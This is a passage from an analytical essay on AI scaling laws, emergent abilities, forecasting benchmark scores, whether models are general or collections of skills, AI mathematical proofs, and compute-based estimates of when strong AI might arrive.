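*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how abilities could arrive suddenly while average prediction error falls smoothly. It proposes that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, called quanta, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers. A network either has a unit or lacks it, but average error would still fall smoothly because each unit is one of thousands and has little effect on the average. Training acquires the most frequently useful units first. If the *k*th unit is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and each unit removes the same amount of error whenever it is needed, then a network with *n* units has a reducible error proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.4, a network with ten times as many units would have about 40% as much reducible error.

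Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. It consisted of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. Each puzzle asked whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd number of 1s. As the researchers enlarged the network or gave it more data, it learned more of the puzzles, roughly from the most common to the rarest. It learned each one fairly suddenly, while the total error fell along a smooth curve.

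The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the error of Pythia, a family of openly available models, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the error dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell over several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many units at once. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory then fits both sudden and gradual curves. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly error falls with longer training.

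If the theory is roughly right, generality consists of many skills that arrive at different times, so it should build up gradually. Individual skills could still come as a surprise, because learning a rarely used skill barely changes the average error.

### Chance in when abilities arrive

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot see how much the result depends on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained a single model at each size could see a sudden jump from failure to success. The split remained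 under a continuous measure of error. No model below a certain size succeeded, but that minimum was well below the size at which most did.

Repeating the experiment on full language models would have cost too much, so the team started with two finished models. They reset part of each one's top layers at random 80 times and trained the resulting copies further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which could not even answer in the required format. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently learned the format.

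Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what changes inside a model when an ability arrives. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten models with different random starts, and each model had 154 saved copies from a training run of 143,000 steps. In the main test, a model received a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and it passed if it gave the missing token the highest probability. They searched the saved copies for the first one that passed.

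All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters eventually learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely among models of the same size. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Copies were saved every 1,000 steps for most of the run, so the change took less than 1% of training. The team saw similar jumps in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

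The explanation lies in the transformer's attention heads, which control how much each position in a text draws on each earlier position. Baherwani and colleagues ran the test string through the copy of the model saved just after the ability appeared and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran the string through the copy saved just before, replaced one head's pattern at a time with its later version, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Transferring the patterns of up to 16 of the most influential heads together gave the earlier copy most of the missing ability. For the string task, the model needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that located what to copy. Most of the other machinery was apparently already in place, and the ability appeared when these attention patterns formed.

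Artificial tasks with a known correct pattern showed why models can take so long to learn it. In one task, models had to apply a simple local rule to rows of cells. With rows of 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right cells, the model learned almost immediately.

Even within one model, different strings became solvable at different times. A score averaged over many strings would therefore rise less abruptly than the result for any one of them. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for different strings still overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, so the models probably used much of the same mechanism for different strings.

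The models in this study were tiny by current standards, and the abilities were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire sophisticated abilities in the same way. If they do, luck should matter most for abilities that models of a given size can only just acquire, which are the ones forecasters most want to know about.

### Forecasting scores on known tests

Developers can use scaling laws to forecast average prediction error if they run the small experiments carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a scaling law in models with as few as 4 million parameters. They could not see it when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, and it was accurate only when they tried 256. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same error have the same capabilities, even if nobody can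 tell in advance what those capabilities will be. The experiments with random starts suggest that this is truer of overall performance than of individual skills.

Test scores are harder to forecast, particularly when every existing model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance earlier in pretraining, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The team measured this shift for different numbers of examples and extrapolated back to the few a user might put in a prompt. On four tests, they predicted to within 0.1 the pretraining error at which the ability would appear. In some cases they did so using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed for it to appear.

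By the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, quadrupling the computation for a network of 3 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens lowers its prediction error by only about 0.07, so a forecast that misses by 0.1 could be wrong by more than a factor of four in computation. The team's worst forecasts could be that far off, but many were much closer.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard tests, and one of these, a general factor, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family of models, the general factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, which is some of the best evidence that broad ability grows gradually. A formula fitted to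 weaker models also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. However, the prediction used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, so nobody could have made it in that form before GPT-4 was trained.

The longest-range forecasts come from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers made tests easier by giving models part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence each token of the answer. Weak models that scored near zero without help scored higher with it, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted one formula to the combined effects of help and scale, then set the help to zero to forecast how a larger model would score unaided.

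Researchers used hints to forecast how a model trained with 10^23 operations would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, based on models trained with at most 10^20. The forecast was within three percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard method's worst forecast was nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by three points.

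Random variation in training also affected these forecasts. The average error on GSM8K was 3.3 points when the team averaged several random starts at most model sizes, but 10.2 points when it used only one. The main comparison also excluded any combination of test and model family in which every model scored zero. It therefore shows how well the method predicts the rise of an ability that does appear, but gives little evidence about whether the method would wrongly predict one that does not.

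### Abilities that do not improve

Larger models do worse on some tests, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two older families of models, OPT and Pythia. As OPT grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, its average error on MMLU mathematics questions fell by 31%, but its accuracy stayed at 19–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy at plain arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín ran these experiments in January 2024 and does not claim that the ceiling applies to newer systems. AI has now proved new mathematical theorems, so the ceiling was evidently not a limit on language models in general. The results do show that average error can fall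 without progress on a particular test, and that a flat score, even over a 240-fold increase in size, is not enough to tell a permanent limit from an ability that has yet to arrive.

### Abilities that nobody has tested

All three forecasting methods depend on an existing test. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, hints require a worked solution or a stronger model, and Ruan's method requires scores. A developer might forecast the next model's average error almost exactly, and its scores on 50 tests to within a few points, without learning that the model will be able to do something none of those tests measures. Wei and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that people probably did not know the full range of tasks that existing models could perform from a prompt.

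Ruan's general factor helps somewhat, because an untested ability that resembles the tested ones will probably improve with them. Surprises are more likely when an ability depends on a rarely used skill or on a long series of steps that must all succeed. More tests would reduce surprises, but van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to find problems with verified solutions that the best models cannot already solve. Their method would then be hardest to apply to the abilities in which machines surpass people.

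## Whether present systems are general or only broad collections of skills

Ruan's team found that one factor accounts for most of the differences between language models' test scores. General intelligence could explain this, but a company that improved hundreds of separate skills with every release would produce much the same pattern. Engineers would have more work left if the models are collections of skills, because someone would need to supply each missing skill, whereas a general system should be able to take up an unfamiliar kind of intellectual work with little help.

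### What each side would count as general

Some people count a system as general if it can do enough different things. Genewein and colleagues, for example, define AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks language models became general years ago. He told Musser that the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. In people, language and reasoning can be separated, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division.

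The result of a test of breadth depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. If a list contains 90 exam subjects and ten practical jobs, a system that is good only at exams will pass about 90% of it, but if the proportions are reversed, it will pass only about 10%. A fair test would draw its tasks from the work people do, and they would be chosen before anyone has checked which ones the machine is good at.

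Chollet's 2019 definition instead concerns how efficiently a system learns. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to translate Basque equally well, one from a grammar and 1,000 sentences, the other from ten million sentences. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. Joscha Bach, a researcher who used the term AGI early on, made a similar complaint to Musser. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still reason better.

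Chollet's own puzzles show how hard this is to measure. In December 2024 he reported that OpenAI's model o3 had scored 76% on the original ARC set within a fixed budget, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. The earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. o3 was given only a few examples of each rule, which suggests efficient learning. However, OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, which prepared it well for the format. Chollet's team has since issued harder sets, including small games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal.

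Psychologists have a statistical test of generality. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single factor, *g*, influenced all the scores. The equivalent claim about machines is that one factor accounts for most of the differences between models' scores.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls people "realists" if they think intelligence is a single capacity and "pluralists" if they think it is many. One of its examples for the pluralist side is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking distance and direction. In a forest this method would be much worse than using landmarks, so pluralists see no sense in ranking the two. When scores on many tests rise together, realists see progress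 towards one general ability, while pluralists see progress on those tests. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out a weakness in pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. The dispute matters less for strong AI than for ants, because machines can be judged by how well they do human jobs, however they work internally.

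### Proofs

AI's recent mathematics shows how far present systems can go in a single field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model, Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an independent checker found no errors in nearly 1.5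 million declarations.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is calculated like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs show that for the permanent it grows faster than any fixed power. Two companies' systems produced proofs within a day of each other, so the ability is not limited to one project.

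The model's own contribution varies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge, an expert who guided Claude repeatedly over several months, and OpenAI, which obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, even though the Riemann hypothesis is the more important problem.

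One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can even slightly improve on the standard approximate methods unless P = NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years and read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code is a redundant way of writing information that makes errors easy to detect, and this one was neither of the two she would have expected. The new code counts against the idea that models can only rearrange what people have already written. Still, a new construction for a problem people had already stated is a smaller step than a new theory such as general relativity.

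Moshkovitz also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. Many citations were irrelevant, and she had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to piece together, from claims scattered through the text, a clear statement of what one part of the construction achieved. A human mathematician who could invent such a code could normally explain it better. The mismatch probably arises because a program can check a proof and reward it during training, but there is no equally reliable way to reward a clear explanation.

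Aaronson lists other results from the same release, in quantum computing, matrix multiplication, multiplying whole numbers and counting the ways to pair off points in a network. The systems are clearly general within mathematics. But mathematics is the subject where developers can most easily create practice material, so these proofs show little about how a model would perform in a field where it had practised less.

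### Exams, robots and research proposals

Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects. Specialists in many disciplines wrote its questions, which are difficult and have definite answers. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The starting score was artificially low because the makers had kept only questions that leading models of the day got wrong, and tools such as web search make some questions easier. Even so, practice in a few subjects can't easily explain a rise of 66 points across so many subjects in under two years. However, the exam doesn't test work on questions without known answers, which makes up much of intellectual work.

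Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, which is very different from answering exam questions. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Twenty years ago, almost nobody would have expected a text-prediction program to do this at all. This result is some evidence that abilities carry over to new settings, though outsiders can't know how much robot data or simulation OpenAI included in training.

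Models do much worse at judging research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. They scored near chance or below it, and the title of Wang's post names the one below: *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*

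The newer models have not necessarily got worse. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would agree with the experts on 46 of the 92 on average, and would reach 55, or 60%, about 4% of the time. Because 60% was the best score of several models, luck is a more likely explanation than that 4% suggests, and the original result may have been little better than guessing. The test does show a large gap between models and people on both occasions. METR's staff saw a similar weakness in the models' designs for new evaluations, none of which they found useful.

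GPT-6.2 Astra can steer a humanoid through most of a set of tasks, but it can't tell a better research proposal from a worse one. A person with the same profile would seem very strange. People are uneven too, though, and an excellent surgeon may be hopeless at choosing investments. People are general mainly because they can learn new skills, as the surgeon could learn to choose investments well. An uneven profile is therefore strong evidence against a claim that a system has broad skills, but only weak evidence against a claim that it can learn new ones.

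### What task length measures

METR's time horizon puts many tasks on a single scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation usually measures a task's human time by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs the model on the task several times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* the model's horizon, the curve has roughly the form

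P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. With β = 1 and a two-hour horizon, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people.

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes in March 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. By then the estimates had become very uncertain. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were too long for it to complete. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for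 only five of them and estimated the rest. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues, under a title that describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure", added much longer tasks.

Two independent analyses from this autumn examined how reliable AI time horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going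 from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is solid evidence that models keep improving, but successive doublings do not represent equal gains in ability.

The most revealing result about generality is how GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, performed on tasks of about the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the time a task takes people measured its difficulty for GPT-5, the results would have been mixed on nearly all of them. Instead, GPT-5 seems to have had what some tasks required and lacked what others required. This pattern fits a collection of skills better than a single ability, although a general reasoner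 with gaps in its knowledge could also produce it.

The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic marking. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### One factor behind many scores

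A common factor gives a more direct way to ask whether one ability lies behind the results. An analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Scores on different tests have different spreads, so the analyst converts each to a standard scale by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The next step is to find the weights for which the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. That sum is the first factor. If all *K* tests have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first factor's share of the total variation is

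(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five unrelated tests the share is 20%, so even a worthless factor scores above zero. With correlations of 0.875, it is 90%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five main tests: MMLU, school mathematics, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. The first factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The figure is usually 40–60% in people, but this difference does not mean that the models of 2024 were more generally intelligent than people.

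The difference is probably because the models came from different years. If a school gave the same tests to pupils aged five to 18, nearly all the scores would rise together because older children do better at everything. Krakauer estimated how much each test's scores rise per year and subtracted that trend, which is like comparing each child only with others of the same age. All ten correlations between tests stayed positive, and the first factor still accounted for 77%.

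That is good evidence of a common factor, but it doesn't establish a common ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson gave an alternative explanation in 1916. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated small skills and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of the 500 skills that each uses, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. With five such tests, the first factor accounts for 60% of the variation, even though no general ability exists. Money could have a similar effect in AI, because a developer with more chips and better data can improve its model's mathematics, programming and science together. A study of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, found that the first factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, and it called what the tests measured "achievement" rather than intelligence.

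The decline in Krakauer's title is in the share of variation on the five tests that the first factor accounted for. It fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes this to developers starting to specialise, after a period when everyone was building larger networks in much the same way. But each group contained only seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and when most models do well on a test, the small remaining differences depend more on chance, which weakens correlations. Krakauer later obtained a figure of 64% with four tests, but it is based on only four models and could easily be an accident. There was a hint of a second factor among the same four models, separating long chains of reasoning from recall, but there were too few models for Krakauer to test whether it was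 more than chance.

After Krakauer removes the first factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests become negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer treats this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the method would produce this average anyway. All five tests had nearly equal weights in the first factor, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to almost zero. A model that is above its own general level on one test must therefore be below it on others. If the five scores have equal spreads, this forces the average correlation to −1/4. The pairs that still correlated positively are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming, which suggests some finer structure beneath the common factor but not a trade-off between skills.

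### Do gains carry over, and do the gaps close?

The two descriptions lead to different predictions about work that developers have not trained a model to do. If models have a general ability, practice at mathematics and programming should also make them better at planning a clinical trial or judging a grant application. If they are collections of skills, that practice should help only with work that uses the same skills.

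Newsroom America describes the central question about METR's results as whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work. The evidence so far suggests that it does so only partly. Earlier METR research found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the benchmark figures were projections and the companies did not choose or time their tasks as METR does, but a timing error alone would have to be very large to explain the gap.

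Real work also requires knowledge of the particular company and project. METR says the human times in its tests resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer, not someone who already knows the code. Some of the gap may therefore come from models' lack of context or inability to keep learning on the job, rather than from narrow reasoning. A brilliant new employee would have the same trouble at first, but would learn what they needed within a few weeks.

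Models have caught up in only some of their weak areas. Multi-digit addition, once a standard example of what small models could not do, is no longer a problem, and models have gone from failing nearly all of Humanity's Last Exam to answering most of it. They have not visibly improved as much at judging research proposals. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Moshkovitz's reaction to the Unique Games proof makes Goertzel's view hard to accept as a general claim, but a model could be inventive in mathematics without being original elsewhere.

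If horizons in different fields all grow at the same rate, a field that starts behind will stay behind by the same factor but will eventually reach any given level. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. People could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on whether they looked only at the ratio between a model's best and worst fields, which would not change, or only at its worst field, which would improve rapidly.

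The results best fit the view that models have some reasoning ability that applies across many subjects, plus skills that depend on how much practice their developers could supply. This would make them more general than a collection of narrow tools, but still unable to learn every intellectual job.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

A developer could test directly whether skill carries over between fields by keeping one field out of the later stages of training. It might take three copies of a pretrained model, train one heavily on mathematics and programming, train another on geology, and leave the third unchanged. Suppose the unchanged copy scores 40% on new geological problems and the geology copy scores 80%. If the mathematics copy scores 70%, its training produced three quarters of the gain that geology training did, and if it scores 44%, only a tenth. Outsiders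 can't do this with the leading models because they don't know what went into the training.

Outsiders can measure learning, for example by inventing a card game or a small artificial language, giving people and models the same examples, and counting how many each needs to reach a given standard. If models' general ability is growing, new models should need fewer examples than old ones. The testers would need a new kind of task each time, not just new details, because developers can train models on any format that becomes familiar.

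Another test is whether a model's successor can solve the tasks that the model fails at every attempt. If the successor is more general, it should solve many of them, even in fields where its developers made no special effort. If it is a larger collection of skills, it should improve in the fields it was trained on and keep failing wherever nobody has found a way to mark the answers automatically. Research judgement would be a good field to test, but this would require a larger test than TASTE, with about 200 pairs rather than 92, to have a good chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing.

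Finally, researchers could use the common factor to predict new results instead of summarising old scores. They could take models of similar age and training cost, calculate the factor from written tests, and use it to predict which will be best at steering the humanoid. If release date and cost predict the ranking just as well, the factor does not improve the prediction.

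## Whether a century is long enough

The time engineers will need to supply what present systems lack depends on ideas and on inputs such as chips, money and electricity. Ideas have no growth rate, but people can measure and extrapolate the inputs, so most attempts to predict when strong AI will arrive start with them. Many use the human brain as their standard.

### How much computation a brain does

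*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) estimates that the brain performs roughly 10^17 operations a second. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each (the junctions between neurons), 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10^14 by starting with the retina, which finds edges in an image. Programmers knew how much computation a robot needs for the same job, and Moravec scaled that up to the whole brain.

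*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most thorough estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match what a brain can do. He estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that a computer needs between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each one. He also used physics to set an upper bound. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, and a brain runs on only about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

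Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to run a program as able as a human brain, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. He called the science "very far from settled", but if he is roughly right, fast enough computers already existed when he wrote. A $10,000 chip could do about 10^14 operations a second, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10^17. Nobody had such a program, though, and producing one by training takes far more computation than running it.

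### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared this training with several amounts of computation taken from biology, which she called anchors.

Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. The highest was the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Her estimates for neural networks of roughly the brain's size fell between these. They varied with how long a system has to act before it learns whether it did well. In 2020 her combined forecast gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050,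 and two years later she moved the date to 2040.

Developers have already passed the lowest anchor. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which made it the largest known training run when the model came out in July 2025. That is 500 times the anchor, and more than the computation in a childhood even at the top of Carlsmith's range. Grok 4 could not do everything an adult can, so matching a childhood's computation is evidently not enough with present methods.

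The evolutionary anchor is more useful for judging whether a century is long enough because it allows for so much computation. If engineers had as much computation as all of evolution and still failed, a shortage of computation could hardly be the reason. Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, and newer models may well have used several times as much computation as Grok 4. A starting point between 10^26 and 10^27 is therefore cautious, and it leaves a gap of 14 to 15 powers of ten.

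### Closing the gap at past rates

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Computation per dollar has grown at that rate for six decades, while spending and algorithmic efficiency have grown at theirs for about one decade. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, close to the combined rate for computation per dollar and spending (1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75). If computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes *k* / log₁₀ *g* years to increase by *k* powers of ten.

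| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar only | 1.5 | 80–85 |
| Hardware and spending, as in the largest training runs | 4 | 23–25 |
| Hardware and algorithms, with spending frozen | 4.5 | 21–23 |
| All three, rounded down | 10 | 14–15 |

All of these results fit within a century, but some of the growth behind them cannot last that long. Spending is the clearest example. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than a billion times as much in 23 years, or about 10,000 times what the whole world produces in a year.

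If spending on a single run can instead rise to 1% of world output, or a little over $1 trillion, that supplies about three powers of ten, but the increase can't be repeated. Hardware improvements have to supply the other 11 or 12, which takes 62 to 68 years at 1.5-fold a year. This is still less than a century, but it assumes that a trend that has lasted 60 years will last another 60.

Engineers are very unlikely to match evolution's computation operation for operation within a century, because doing so would take too much energy. At Landauer's limit, one joule can erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. If each arithmetic operation erased only one bit, 10^41 operations would use more than two years of the world's present electricity supply. Real arithmetic operations consist of many smaller logical steps, often thousands, so an ordinary computer at the limit would need thousands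 of years' supply. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

They would have to do so only if they could find no better method than evolution's, which was blind. The growth rate for algorithms is therefore the most important of the three, and also the hardest to interpret. Researchers measure it on things machines can already do, for example by finding how much less computation a modern network needs to match the best image classifier of 2012. Nobody can measure how fast the computation needed for an ability is falling when no machine has that ability yet. If the threefold rate did apply, hardware and algorithms together would supply the 11 or 12 powers of ten in 17 or 18 years.

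If the requirement is 10^34, halfway between 10^27 and 10^41 in powers of ten, hardware would have to provide a 10,000-fold increase in computation under the same trillion-dollar spending limit. That would take 23 years without better algorithms. A century is therefore long enough for the very large increase in computation needed, even on pessimistic assumptions about spending, unless the requirement is close to the evolutionary anchor and algorithms stop improving.

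### Chips, electricity and money

Long interruptions are also possible, though the averages don't show them. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a war or an earthquake there could hold back the whole industry for years. Chip factories also keep getting more expensive. Bostrom noted in the late 1990s that a modern one could cost over $2 billion, and a leading one now costs roughly ten times as much. He trusted Moore's law for only about another 15 years, and thought forecasts beyond that would have to be based directly on what physics allows.

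Electricity supply could become a limit sooner than physics does. If a large training run draws 300 megawatts and that figure doubles every year, a run ten years later would draw about 300 gigawatts, well over half of average US electricity consumption. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and residents in many places oppose new data centres because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. A company can spread a run over several sites or move abroad, but both take time and money.

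Continued spending also depends on investors believing that the next, more expensive model will pay for itself. If they lose that confidence, spending may fall for years, as it did in earlier "AI winters". But the hardware companies have already bought would still work, and existing abilities would get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if better chips and algorithms cut costs fourfold a year, work that needs $1 billion of computation today would need just under $1,000 in ten years. More researchers could then afford to experiment, though none of them could afford to train a frontier model.

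Growth that meets such obstacles usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. Genewein and colleagues think progress could continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade, but that present methods might also reach their limits by then. Whether AI reaches strong general intelligence within a century depends less on when growth slows than on how capable AI has become by that point.

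### Deliberate delay

People might also choose to develop AI more slowly. Bostrom expected the profits from each improvement to overcome any resistance until machines reached human level, and thought serious political opposition might appear after that. Such opposition has appeared earlier, partly inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said the world lacks the tools to do this.

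Their concern is widely shared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

A slowdown of five or ten years would greatly change forecasts for 2030 but have little effect on a forecast for 2126. To keep strong AI out of reach for a century, governments would have to maintain a worldwide ban through many changes of leadership, while better algorithms and cheaper chips made the ban easier to break. Such a ban is possible, as is a war or other disaster that ends the research. Both possibilities lower the probability that strong AI will exist by a given date, though neither event would show that the engineering was too hard.

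### Whether the anchors measure the right thing

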